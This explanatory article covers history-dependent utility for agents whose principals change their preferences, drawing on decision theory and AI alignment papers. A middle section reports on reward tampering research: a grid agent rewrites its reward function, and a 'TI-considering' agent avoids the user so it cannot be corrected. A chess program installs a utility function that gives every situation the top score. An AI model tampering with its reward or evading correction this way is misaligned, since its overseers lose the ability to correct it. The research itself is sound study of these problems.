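# Utility over whole histories as a way to absorb a principal's changing preferences

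## Preferences, utility functions and plans over time

In decision theory, a history-dependent utility function describes an agent's goals by assigning one number to each complete course of events, whereas simpler approaches score only the final state. This is useful when an agent works for somebody whose preferences change.

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, such as a person, a firm or, in much recent work, an AI system. Many agents act on behalf of another person or body, called the principal, as a solicitor acts for a client. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models an AI agent whose human principal's standard of judgement can change, sometimes because of what the agent does. In the model, θ stands for the principal's current standard. The same step (with the same starting state, action and result) may score well under θ and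 badly under a later θ′.

An agent that serves whatever its principal wants at each moment can undo on Tuesday the work it did on Monday if the principal's preferences change. One proposed fix is to give the agent a single, unchanging utility function over entire histories, where each history includes the principal's changing attitudes (her preferences, beliefs and feelings, so far as they affect her evaluations). Critics object that almost any behaviour maximises some function of this kind, so requiring an agent to maximise one rules out very little.

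### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferring A to B means taking A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. An agent's preference ordering is the whole set of such comparisons. Theorists usually require this ordering to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. Completeness is the more doubtful requirement, since it is not obvious that a reasonable person must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

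If there are finitely many options and the ordering meets both conditions, one can assign each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. A utility function is such an assignment. So far the numbers represent only the order of the options, which means 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 1,000.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure how much better one option is than another. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise. If she stops minding which she gets once the chance of Cardiff rises to three-quarters, then Bangkok scores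 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff scores 5, Bangkok scores 4, which is again three-quarters of the way up.

This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies this assumption for an agent whose ranking of lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, meets four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If the ranking meets all four, there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent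 ranks lotteries by expected utility. Conversely, any agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all four conditions. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Because the zero and unit of each person's utility function can be chosen freely, the theorem gives no way of telling whether Bangkok means more to one traveller than to another. If one person's ordering changes between this year and next, the theorem also gives no way of comparing the strength of her preferences across the two years.

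The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome, and this can determine whether someone's preferences violate independence. In a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in a 66% chance of $2,400, which both options in the first choice include and both options in the second lack, so holding both preferences violates independence. The conflict disappears if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" is a different and worse outcome than plain "nothing". Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so whether these are different outcomes depends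 on the agent.

### A tree with two decision points

Decision theorists draw sequences of choices as trees. Each fork is a decision point, each branch is an available action, and each tip is a final outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens on his way home to Ithaca. At the first decision point, he either orders his crew to tie him to the mast or sails unrestrained. If they tie him up, he reaches Ithaca after some humiliation and has no more choices to make. If he sails unrestrained, he reaches a second decision point when he hears the sirens' song, where he either stays on the island for good or continues home with his dignity intact.

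A history is a complete path through such a tree. It includes every state and every action of the agent, in order, along with the principal's attitudes if the agent has a principal. Ulysses's tree contains three histories. A partial history is the part of a history that has happened by a given point, for instance "sailed unrestrained and heard the song". A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible partial history, including those that the policy itself will prevent. Ulysses has two actions at each of two decision points, so he has four policies. Two of them lead to the same history, because if he is tied to the mast he never acts on his rule for the island.

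Chance adds one more step. Suppose there is a one-in-ten risk that a storm wrecks the ship before it nears the sirens. Each policy now leads to one history with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, which is to say that each policy amounts to a lottery over histories. Writing π for a policy, h for a history and u for the utility function, the expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · u(h),

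the sum, over all histories, of the probability of each history under that policy times its utility.

### Scoring the end or scoring the whole route

The formula works whatever u depends on, and a common choice is the final state alone. Suppose a woman wants to spend Saturday afternoon at the top of a hill. She can take a footpath or a cable car, and she can change from one to the other at a station halfway up. If her utility depends only on the final state, all the ways up have equal utility, since each gets her to the top at three o'clock.

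Most hill-walkers do not feel that way. Suppose that she gives 10 to walking the whole way, 5 to riding the whole way, and only 4 to doing half of each, which leaves her tired without having climbed the whole hill on foot. These are utilities of histories, and the final state does not determine them. They also cannot be calculated by scoring each leg separately and adding the scores. If they could, the two unmixed routes would have the same total utility as the two mixed routes, because each pair contains each leg once on foot and once by cable car. But the unmixed routes total 15 and the mixed routes total 8.

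Nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions excludes such a function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states the theorem for preferences over probability distributions of histories. It also shows how to turn the result into step-by-step rewards. The reward for the next step is the utility of the history with that step added, minus the utility of the history without it. A reward of this type depends on everything that came before. For the walker, the second leg on foot is worth 6 points more than the second leg by cable car if she walked the first, and one point less if she rode. Engineers normally give learning systems a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The existence of a Markov reward requires a further axiom.

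### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the plan it judges best at every later point the plan leads to. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes the condition as agreement between planned and actual choice, in the absence of new information or error. An agent can respond to new information without being inconsistent. For example, a traveller who plans to walk if it is dry and take the bus if it rains keeps to her plan when she takes the bus in the rain.

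Ulysses's preferences are inconsistent over time. Before he sails, he most prefers the history in which he hears the Sirens' song unbound and goes home, but once he hears the song he would rather stay. Lotito's review describes three ways of handling this conflict. A myopic agent ignores it, sets out for the best history and ends up on the island. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later, discards the plans it would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. For Ulysses, that means being tied to the mast. A resolute agent adopts the original plan and carries it out against its later preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia casts doubt on resolute choice because choosing against one's preferences "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". Sophistication is the safer course, though Ulysses has to give up his first choice.

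People easily confuse dynamic consistency with separability. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (2010), which reports an experiment on separability, defines it as the principle that behaviour is independent of history and of eventualities that the agent can no longer reach. The hill-walker is dynamically consistent, but her choices are not separable. At the halfway station, she walks on if she came on foot and rides on if she came by cable car, although the path and the cable car ahead are the same in both cases. Yet her best plan at the bottom was to walk all the way, and halfway up it still is. Ulysses can choose at the island purely by what lies ahead of him and still depart from his plan, so his choices can be separable but dynamically inconsistent.

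How much of this counts as a failure of separability again depends on how the outcomes are described. If the endpoints of the tree are labelled only "at the top", the walker's past influences her choice between identical outcomes. If they are labelled with whole histories, "walked all the way" and "walked half and rode half" are different outcomes, and her past is already part of them.

The difference between dynamic consistency and separability has mattered in economics. Several writers argued that anyone who violates independence, as in Allais's puzzle, will also depart from her own plans and so expose herself to losses. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes the economist Mark Machina's reply that such arguments tacitly assume a version of separability over time, which people with those preferences reject. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* lists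 dynamic consistency and separability as distinct principles, which theorists can combine with a principle about reducing sequences of choices to single choices to derive expected utility.

Stationarity is another condition that can sound like constancy over time. Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two dated rewards depends only on the rewards and the gap between the dates. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes it from time invariance, which requires the agent to rank rewards the same way at every date, counting time from the moment of choice. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $101 in a week, but prefers $101 in five weeks to $100 in four. Her preferences are not stationary. If she takes the $100 when the four weeks have passed, she ranks immediate and delayed money as she did before, so her preferences are time invariant, but she has broken her plan. If she waits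 for the $101, she has kept her plan, but her preferences are not time invariant. Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency (his term for dynamic consistency in this setting) imply the third.

He also offered students at the University of British Columbia choices of this kind and repeated them four or five weeks later. More than half were time consistent, and only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the rest had stationary preferences too, so stationarity was a poor guide to who would stick to a decision. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. In his example, a person's preferences about drinking wine violate stationarity, although she never disagrees with her future self about whether to have wine on day ten.

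The confusion matters when the principal is a group. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) examine the claim that any social preference not dictated by a single member must be time inconsistent. They reply that such preferences cannot be stationary but can be time consistent if they are not required to be time invariant.

### What a coherence argument claims

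A coherence argument holds that an agent's choices should fit a single utility function because otherwise the agent can be led into a loss by its own standards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates the idea with fruit. Suppose that a shopper prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No assignment of numbers fits these preferences, since each fruit would need a higher number than the next, all the way round the cycle.

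Suppose someone prefers a quince to an apple, a pear to a quince, and an apple to a pear, each by more than a penny's worth. She starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny to swap it for a quince, another penny to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She agreed to every trade, but she has an apple again and is three pence poorer.

She can avoid this by looking ahead. If she knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can see that the last swap would bring her back to an apple, so she stops at the quince, having paid one penny for a fruit she prefers to her apple. Gustafsson accepts this, but gives another version that works against a shopper who knows the whole sequence in advance. The trader first asks for a penny to leave her alone with her apple. If she refuses, he offers a pear for the apple, and the dealing ends if she takes it. If she refuses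 that too, he offers a quince for the apple. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the quince, so at the middle offer she is in effect choosing between a pear and a quince, and would take the pear. The first offer is therefore a choice between a pear and an apple that costs a penny. She prefers the apple, so she pays, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

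This shows that cyclic preferences can cause an agent losses. Some writers conclude that an agent which avoids all such losses must be maximising expected utility, though it is disputed whether any theorem establishes this. An agent exposed to a loss also won't necessarily change. As AI Impacts points out, it would have to notice the cycle, care enough about the likely losses and be able to alter its own preferences, and the pressure to do so may often be too weak to matter.

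Gustafsson's shopper has the same preferences from the first offer to the last. Her problem is how those preferences fit together on a single afternoon. An agent can suffer losses for a different reason, when its principal has orderly preferences each day but changes them overnight.

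## How serving current preferences defeats an agent's own plans

### The burger voucher

A woman holds a voucher for a burger at Friday's dinner. At each moment, her assistant does whatever best fits her current preferences. On Monday she decides she would like a salad on Friday instead. Until Monday night the restaurant will change a burger voucher into a salad voucher for £1, so the assistant pays for the swap. By Friday she wants the burger after all, and the assistant pays the restaurant another £1 to change the voucher back. She goes to dinner with the voucher she had at the start, £2 poorer than if the assistant had done nothing.

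Suppose that on each day she would pay more than £1 to get the meal she wants, and that she would have gone back to wanting the burger whatever the assistant did. She ranks the three possible histories differently on Monday than on Friday.

| History | Dinner | Spent | Rank on Monday | Rank on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the burger voucher alone | Burger | £0 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap on Monday, keep the salad | Salad | £1 | 1 | 3 |
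| Swap on Monday, swap back on Friday | Burger | £2 | 3 | 2 |

The assistant's rule leads to the history in the bottom row. On Monday she ranks it last. On Friday she prefers it to the salad. Her Monday and Friday preferences conflict over whether the salad is worth buying, but on both days she ranks leaving the voucher alone above this history.

The fruit shopper lost money because her preferences formed a cycle. This woman's preferences are complete and transitive on both days, and changing one's mind about dinner is not irrational. The assistant's rule did not change, but it uses her ranking instead of one of its own, so the assistant judges by one ranking on Monday and another on Friday. Dynamic consistency depends on the ranking. On Monday the assistant's best plan was to swap and keep the salad, and on Friday it dropped that plan. Although she was the one who changed her mind, the assistant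 failed to plan for it.

The loss occurs even if the woman changes her mind predictably every week, as long as the assistant doesn't allow for it on Monday. Treating her change of mind as new information, like the rain that makes the traveller take the bus, would therefore be a good defence only if nobody could have foreseen the change. Her change of mind also differs from rain because it alters the standard by which the assistant compares the two meals, while rain doesn't change the traveller's opinion of wet walks.

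### Strotz's consumer

Economists first studied this problem in people managing their own affairs. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period. At date τ, she values a consumption plan C at

Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the satisfaction that consumption at date t brings and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is from the present. Her tastes, in the sense of u, never change. The only thing that changes is the present date, and the weights move along with it.

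A consumer who weights each year by its distance from the present may not keep to her own plans. Suppose she gives this year a weight of 1, next year 1/2 and the year after 1/3. In 1956, she counts 1958 for two-thirds as much as 1957. When 1957 arrives, she counts 1958 for only half as much, so she spends more than she had planned and leaves less for 1958. If the weights had been 1, 1/2 and 1/4, 1958 would have counted for half as much as 1957 in both years, and she would have kept to her plan. Strotz proved that a consumer who keeps reconsidering will always confirm her earlier plan only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which means that the weights fall by the same proportion in every period.

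Strotz called a consumer who fails to notice the problem a spendthrift. One who does notice can precommit, by removing her own future options or attaching a penalty to them, or she can choose as a sophisticated agent does, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz precommitted by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. He thought precommitment would be far more common if people were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

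He saw nothing "patently irrational" in such a conflict with oneself, provided one allows for it. He was less sure that a single self existed whose wishes could settle it. He compared the consumer to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The current head of the family can tie up the money in an irrevocable trust, or spend heavily on his favourites while he still can. An adviser who always obeys the current head is in the same position as the voucher assistant, and may spend the estate's money reversing last year's instructions.

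Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, point out that Strotz's view leaves a separate self to satisfy at each decision. On this view, a saver who chooses an account that she cannot draw on early helps her present self and harms her next one. They suggest that she may instead have one unchanging ranking: the locked account is best, an open account that she spends early is second, and an open account that she leaves untouched is worst, because she finds resisting temptation too unpleasant. She behaves the same way on both readings, so her choices cannot show whether her preferences changed. The second reading makes her consistent by counting the availability of the money as part of the outcome.

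### Naive, sophisticated and resolute assistants

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond extended Strotz's analysis from consumption to decision trees in general. Lotito retells his example of a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, would next prefer not to take it, and ranks addiction last. Once the person has started, though, they will prefer to carry on. The tree has the same shape as the voucher tree, with "swap and keep the salad" in place of "take it and stop". Taking the drug causes the reversal, while the woman's preferences change whatever the assistant does, but Hammond's framework covers both cases because it only requires that preferences reverse.

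The naive assistant, called myopic in Lotito's review, is the one in the original story. On Monday it picks the history that ranks first that day and assumes that Friday will go according to plan. On Friday it picks again. It serves her wishes on each day but loses £2 because it never connects the two choices.

A sophisticated assistant reasons backward from Friday. It predicts that if its principal holds a salad voucher then, it will pay to change the voucher back. Swapping on Monday would therefore leave her with a burger and a £2 bill, which she ranks below leaving the voucher alone, so the assistant does nothing. This avoids the loss but does not give her the history she most prefers on Monday, in which she eats the salad for £1. No outside obstacle prevents that history, and the assistant rules it out only because it knows that it would not carry it out.

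The escape also depends on the assistant foreseeing that she will change her mind. If it thinks on Monday that this is unlikely, swapping may be sensible, but she still ends up £2 poorer if she changes her mind.

A resolute assistant swaps on Monday and keeps the salad voucher on Friday. Of the three approaches, only this one carries out Monday's best plan, but it produces the worst of the three histories by Friday's ranking. It also overrules another person, who may be asking for a burger at the time, whereas someone who is resolute on her own behalf overrules only herself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Obeying the earlier instruction carries out her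 plan but overrides her present autonomy.

Precommitment can produce the same history without resolve. If the restaurant sold a salad voucher that nobody could exchange, the assistant could buy it on Monday and would have no decision to make on Friday. But precommitment is less flexible. If the kitchen ran out of salad, she would have no dinner.

Hammond found a further problem that affects both sophisticated and naive choosers. In his abstract, on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, he states that under special assumptions the two kinds of choice are coherent only if they coincide, and that otherwise neither corresponds to a preference relation. In the voucher example, the sophisticated assistant keeps the burger voucher when all three histories are available, but buys the salad voucher if the restaurant stops changing vouchers back. Removing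 a history it was never going to bring about reverses its choice between the other two, and no single ranking of the three can produce both choices. Similarly, the naive assistant swaps and swaps back when all three histories are available, but would do nothing if the only alternative were to pay for both swaps.

So the sophisticated assistant avoids a sure loss without having any fixed ranking of the outcomes in the table. This is a reason not to infer that an agent must be maximising one utility function over those outcomes because it avoids such losses, though one could still fit a function by describing the outcomes more finely. The difficulty does not always arise. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which a consumer of a single good would make the same plan whether naive or sophisticated, and an unchanging utility function represents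 that plan.

### Discounting that changes with age

Artificial agents can have Strotz's problem too, because designers usually have them give less weight to distant rewards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, generalised his result to agents whose weights change with age in any way at all. At step k, such an agent maximises

Σ d_t^k · r_t, summed over all t from k onwards,

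where r_t is the reward at step t and d_t^k is the weight that the agent gives it at step k. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α_k such that d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for all t from k onwards. An older agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down together, which has no effect on its choices, but it may not change their proportions.

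An agent that cares equally about every reward up to a fixed final date meets this condition, because the relative weights of the remaining rewards don't change as the date approaches. An agent that at every step cares only about that step and the next one violates it. Lattimore and Hutter put such an agent in an environment where it can stop and collect a reward or wait for a larger one. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1/2, at the second 2/3, at the third 3/4, and so on. At the first step the agent plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. At the second step it also takes the 3/4 into account, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never collects anything.

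The naive agent does badly here because it believes at every step that it will stop at the next one. Lattimore and Hutter also examined an agent that knows how its weights will change, and they modelled its successive selves as players in a game. In their example, the agent's weights at the first step are 2, 1 and 2 for rewards at steps one, two and three. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, worth 8 by those weights, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it must choose between a reward of 3 at the second step, for a weighted total of 5, and rewards of 1 at the second step and 3 at the third, for a weighted total of 9.

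By the second step, the agent gives the present a weight of 3 and the step after a weight of 1. The reward of 3 is then worth 9 to it and the patient option 6, so it will take the 3. A naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it continues in the hope of 9 and gets 5. A sophisticated agent does foresee it and takes the 8 instead. A resolute agent would stick to its original plan and get the full 9.

Lattimore and Hutter regard the sophisticated policy as arguably rational, but they found two drawbacks. First, the game can have more than one solution. In the waiting environment, stopping at every odd step and stopping at every even step are both plans that no later self would have reason to break, but one yields 1/2 and the other 2/3. Second, they proved that sophisticated behaviour is not always equivalent to maximising reward under some other set of weights. Suppose the tempting reward of 3 at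 the second step falls to 1. The sophisticated agent now continues, because its later self will choose the patient option. An agent with one fixed set of weights that took the immediate 4 before would take it again, since the only change is that one alternative has become worse. This is a numerical version of the failure that Hammond identified.

### Optimising the reward function now in force

The weights in those examples are part of the agent's design. In other designs, a user sets the standard and can revise it, which is closer to the voucher case. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied agents that can interfere with the process that rewards them. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function is the program that calculates the reward from the state of the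 world.

In their example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, but it switches to the correct version if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive changes the function to reward both kinds of object, then collects both.

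One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to predict the future states its actions will lead to and score them with its current reward function. If Θ_k is that function's setting at step k and S_t is the state at step t, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps. It gains nothing by making its future reward function more generous, because it scores its plans with the current one. This is the voucher assistant's rule, and it has the same drawback. The agent may push rocks into the goal area and then, when the reward function changes, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

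Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of this agent, which correspond to naive and sophisticated choice. The first, called TI-ignoring (TI stands for time inconsistency), plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. In the grid it doesn't try to avoid the user or change the settings, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. The second, called TI-considering, predicts that its later actions will serve a later reward function. Since a correction would turn those actions against its current goal, it avoids the user and gathers rocks to the end.

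The sophisticated voucher assistant avoided waste by doing nothing, because it had no way to stop the woman from changing her mind. An agent that can prevent such a change may do so to avoid waste. For Everitt and colleagues, the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidental changes or to let the user alter it. Developers may also make this choice unintentionally through their training method. The paper suggests that Q-learning, which values an action on the assumption that the best actions will follow, tends to produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may produce TI-considering ones.

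## Building one utility function that includes the principal's attitudes

If the voucher assistant has a fixed standard of its own, it treats the woman's changes of mind as events and applies that standard to them, as well as to what happens to the voucher and the money.

### Writing attitudes into the history

At each step t, the model records the state s_t, the principal's attitude θ_t and the agent's action a_t. A history of H steps is the sequence

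h = (s_0, θ_0, a_0, s_1, θ_1, a_1, …, s_H, θ_H).

In the voucher case, the state is the voucher the principal holds and the money spent so far, θ is the meal she wants, and the actions are swapping and doing nothing. A utility function U assigns one number to each complete history, which now includes θ, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated as before. U can depend on her attitudes in any way, but it does not change when they do, just as a tax code can stay the same while a person's tax bill changes with her income.

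*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this by extending the Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step choice. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function R(s, a, s′). The paper's Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of possible attitudes and replaces R with a family of reward functions, one R_θ for each attitude. Its transition rule, T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), gives the joint probability of the next state and attitude, given the current state, attitude and action. The model can therefore represent both a woman who would have gone back to burgers anyway and a woman whose assistant talked her into it.

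A DR-MDP does not by itself define a best policy, because its reward functions can disagree. The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every attitude the principal might come to have. The voucher problem is ambiguous because Monday's ranking favours swapping and keeping the salad, while Friday's favours leaving the burger voucher alone. Choosing a U removes the ambiguity, because U specifies how much each attitude counts in scoring each step. The model does not specify which weighting to use. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes one type of function that would fit, which evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time.

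All this assumes that the agent knows θ and how it tends to change. In practice it would have to learn both. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* sketches a method that groups people who currently share an attitude, learns one reward function from each group, and uses records of many people to estimate how attitudes change. The method works only if different people can have the same attitude and attitudes change the same way in everyone.

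### Carrying the past in the state

Standard planning methods need a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but U depends on the whole history. The paper proves that any such problem can be converted by making the state a complete log of the states, attitudes and actions so far. The agent gets no reward until the last step, when its reward is U of the finished log. Each history keeps the same probability and its total reward equals its U, so a policy is best in the new problem exactly when it is best according to U in the old one. Splitting U into rewards given along the way, as with the hill-walker's two legs, would lead to the same choices.

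The conversion is always possible, but the number of possible logs grows quickly. With two vouchers, two possible wishes and two actions, there are only four combinations of voucher and wish at any moment, but more than four billion possible logs after ten steps.

The agent often needs much less than the full log. If U scores each step by the principal's attitude at the time and adds up the scores, the agent needs to know only the current state and her current attitude. The same is true if U depends on whether she gets the dinner she wants on Friday, minus fees, because the agent can count each fee when it pays it. If U also gave credit for matching what she wanted on Monday, the agent would have to remember Monday's wish, but nothing else about the past. The paper leaves open how to tell in general when the full log is necessary.

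If the state includes θ, a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) can cover every case. But if the principal's attitude changes from θ to θ′ during a step, someone still has to decide whether to score that step by the old attitude, the new one or some other. The paper argues that enlarging the state either assumes one answer without argument, usually the attitude at the start of the step, or leaves the question unanswered.

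### Why the agent keeps to its plan

An agent built in this way is dynamically consistent. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent had a reason to abandon its plan, the plan could not have been the best one.

Let π be a policy with the highest expected utility at the start, and let g be a partial history that π reaches with probability q, where q is greater than zero. Suppose that at g the agent finds a different way to continue, σ, whose expected utility from there is higher than that of carrying on with π by some amount d. Now build a new policy π′ by splicing σ into π: follow π everywhere, except that after g, follow σ. Both policies take the same actions on the way to g, so both reach it with probability q. They also agree completely on every history that does not pass through g. The only difference in their expected utility comes from the histories that do:

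EU(π′) − EU(π) = q · d > 0.

So π′ was better than π at the start, which contradicts the assumption that π was the best policy. For example, if the agent had a one-in-five chance of reaching g and could gain 5 points there by departing from its plan, the plan was already 1 point worse than the best one on Monday morning.

Attitudes do not appear in the proof. The agent now compares plans by U, so a change of mind affects the comparison only through the probabilities of histories, as rain does for the traveller. Naive and sophisticated planning lead to the same choices, and neither needs resolve, because the agent is never tempted to leave its plan for something better.

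The argument can fail if any one of four conditions is missing. One is that U must stay the same, because d is a difference in the utility the agent uses at g, while q · d is a difference in the utility it used at the start. The voucher assistant broke this condition every time she changed her mind.

The agent must also update its beliefs by conditioning. On reaching g, it drops the histories that g rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Suppose that on Monday the assistant thinks the principal will want the burger on Friday with probability 0.2 if she has lunch with her sister on Wednesday. If the lunch takes place and the assistant learns nothing else, its estimate should still be 0.2. If the estimate jumps to 0.6 instead, the assistant will evaluate its plan using a different probability from the one it used to make the plan.

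Perfect memory is necessary because the new policy has to act differently after g than elsewhere. Take the hill-walker who would rather walk the second leg if she walked the first and ride it if she rode. If she has forgotten at the halfway station how she got there, she cannot carry out the plan "continue as I began", although it may be the best one.

Finally, nobody may alter the agent, including the agent itself, since an agent with a new utility function or a new policy has no reason to complete the old plan. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that can change its own utility function by typing a command into its system. If it values each future by the utility function it will have then, its best move is to install a function that gives every situation the highest possible score, after which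 it has no reason to try to win at chess. An agent that doesn't realise such changes will affect its later behaviour is indifferent to them, and may damage itself by accident. But if the agent predicts the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function, it will make only changes that leave its later actions just as good by that function, so it satisfies the condition without outside enforcement.

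Their result holds only along the path the agent actually takes, and the splicing proof has the same limit. If π never reaches g, then q is zero, and a terrible continuation there does not lower expected utility at the start. An agent can avoid this by choosing the best continuation at every partial history, including those it expects never to see.

### The voucher again

Suppose U is 10 if on Friday night the woman holds a voucher for the meal she then wants, and 0 otherwise, minus any fees in pounds. In the original story, she is certain to want the burger again by Friday, so doing nothing scores 10. Swapping twice also gets her the burger but costs £2, so it scores 8. Swapping on Monday and keeping the salad scores −1. The assistant therefore chooses to do nothing.

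The sophisticated assistant also did nothing, but it bought the salad if the restaurant stopped changing vouchers back. The assistant with the fixed U still leaves the burger voucher alone without the option to swap back, because removing that option does not affect the scores of the other two, 10 and −1.

Now suppose she might not change her mind. By Friday she wants the burger with probability p and still wants the salad with probability 1 − p. Monday's fee is still £1, but a swap on Friday costs £3.

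If the assistant waits, it pays nothing when she wants the burger and scores 10. When she wants the salad, it pays £3 on Friday and scores 7. The expected utility of waiting is

10p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 3p.

If it swaps on Monday, it scores 9 when she still wants the salad. When she has gone back to the burger, it has to pay £3 on top of Monday's £1 and scores 6. The expected utility of swapping is

9(1 − p) + 6p = 9 − 3p.

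Waiting is better when 7 + 3p is greater than 9 − 3p, which is when p is greater than 1/3.

| Chance that she changes her mind | Wait until Friday | Swap on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 1/4 | 7.75 | 8.25 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

More generally, if Monday's fee is m and Friday's is f, and f is less than the 10 points that the right meal is worth, waiting is better when p is greater than (f − m)/(2f). If the two fees are the same, any chance of a change of mind makes waiting better, because the assistant can buy the same swap later, when it knows what she wants. A higher fee on Friday favours acting early, but the threshold is always below 1/2, so waiting is better if she is as likely as not to change her mind.

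At a probability of 1/4, the assistant swaps on Monday. If she then goes back to preferring the burger, it pays £3 to swap back, and she has the voucher she started with and is £4 poorer. The behaviour is the same as in the original story, but here swapping back was part of Monday's plan, and no other plan had a higher expected utility on Monday, so the assistant has not been inconsistent. With a fixed U, the assistant may still pay to undo its own work, but it accepts this risk only when the plan as a whole is worth it.

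The calculation also gives the assistant a reason to learn more about her. If it knew on Monday what she would want on Friday, it could do nothing if she would want the burger, scoring 10, or pay £1 if she would want the salad, scoring 9. With p at 1/3, it would score 9.33 on average, whereas its best average without knowing is 8. A perfect forecast of her mood would therefore be worth up to £1.33.

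### Past attitudes and present choices

In that example U counts only Friday's wish, so her earlier wishes don't affect what the assistant does on Friday. Under many other functions they do. Suppose U gives 5 points if dinner is what she wanted on Monday and another 5 if it is what she wants on Friday, minus fees. Two women each hold a salad voucher on Friday, want a burger, and can swap for £3. The first wanted a salad on Monday. The second has wanted a burger all week and got a salad voucher because the restaurant made a mistake.

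For the first woman, keeping the salad is worth 5 and swapping is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so her assistant keeps it. For the second, keeping the salad is worth nothing and swapping is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so her assistant swaps. The women are in the same position on Friday and want the same thing, but the first gets a salad because of what she wanted on Monday.

Mark Machina's defence of people whose preferences violate independence relies on a similar dependence. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argued that a risk a person has borne is gone in the sense that she has consumed it, but it can still affect what she prefers next. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. After the toss, the losing child points out that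 their mother preferred tossing a coin to giving the other child the treat, so she should toss again. If the mother ignored the past, she would have to agree, and she would keep tossing for ever. She refuses because the child has already had a fair chance.

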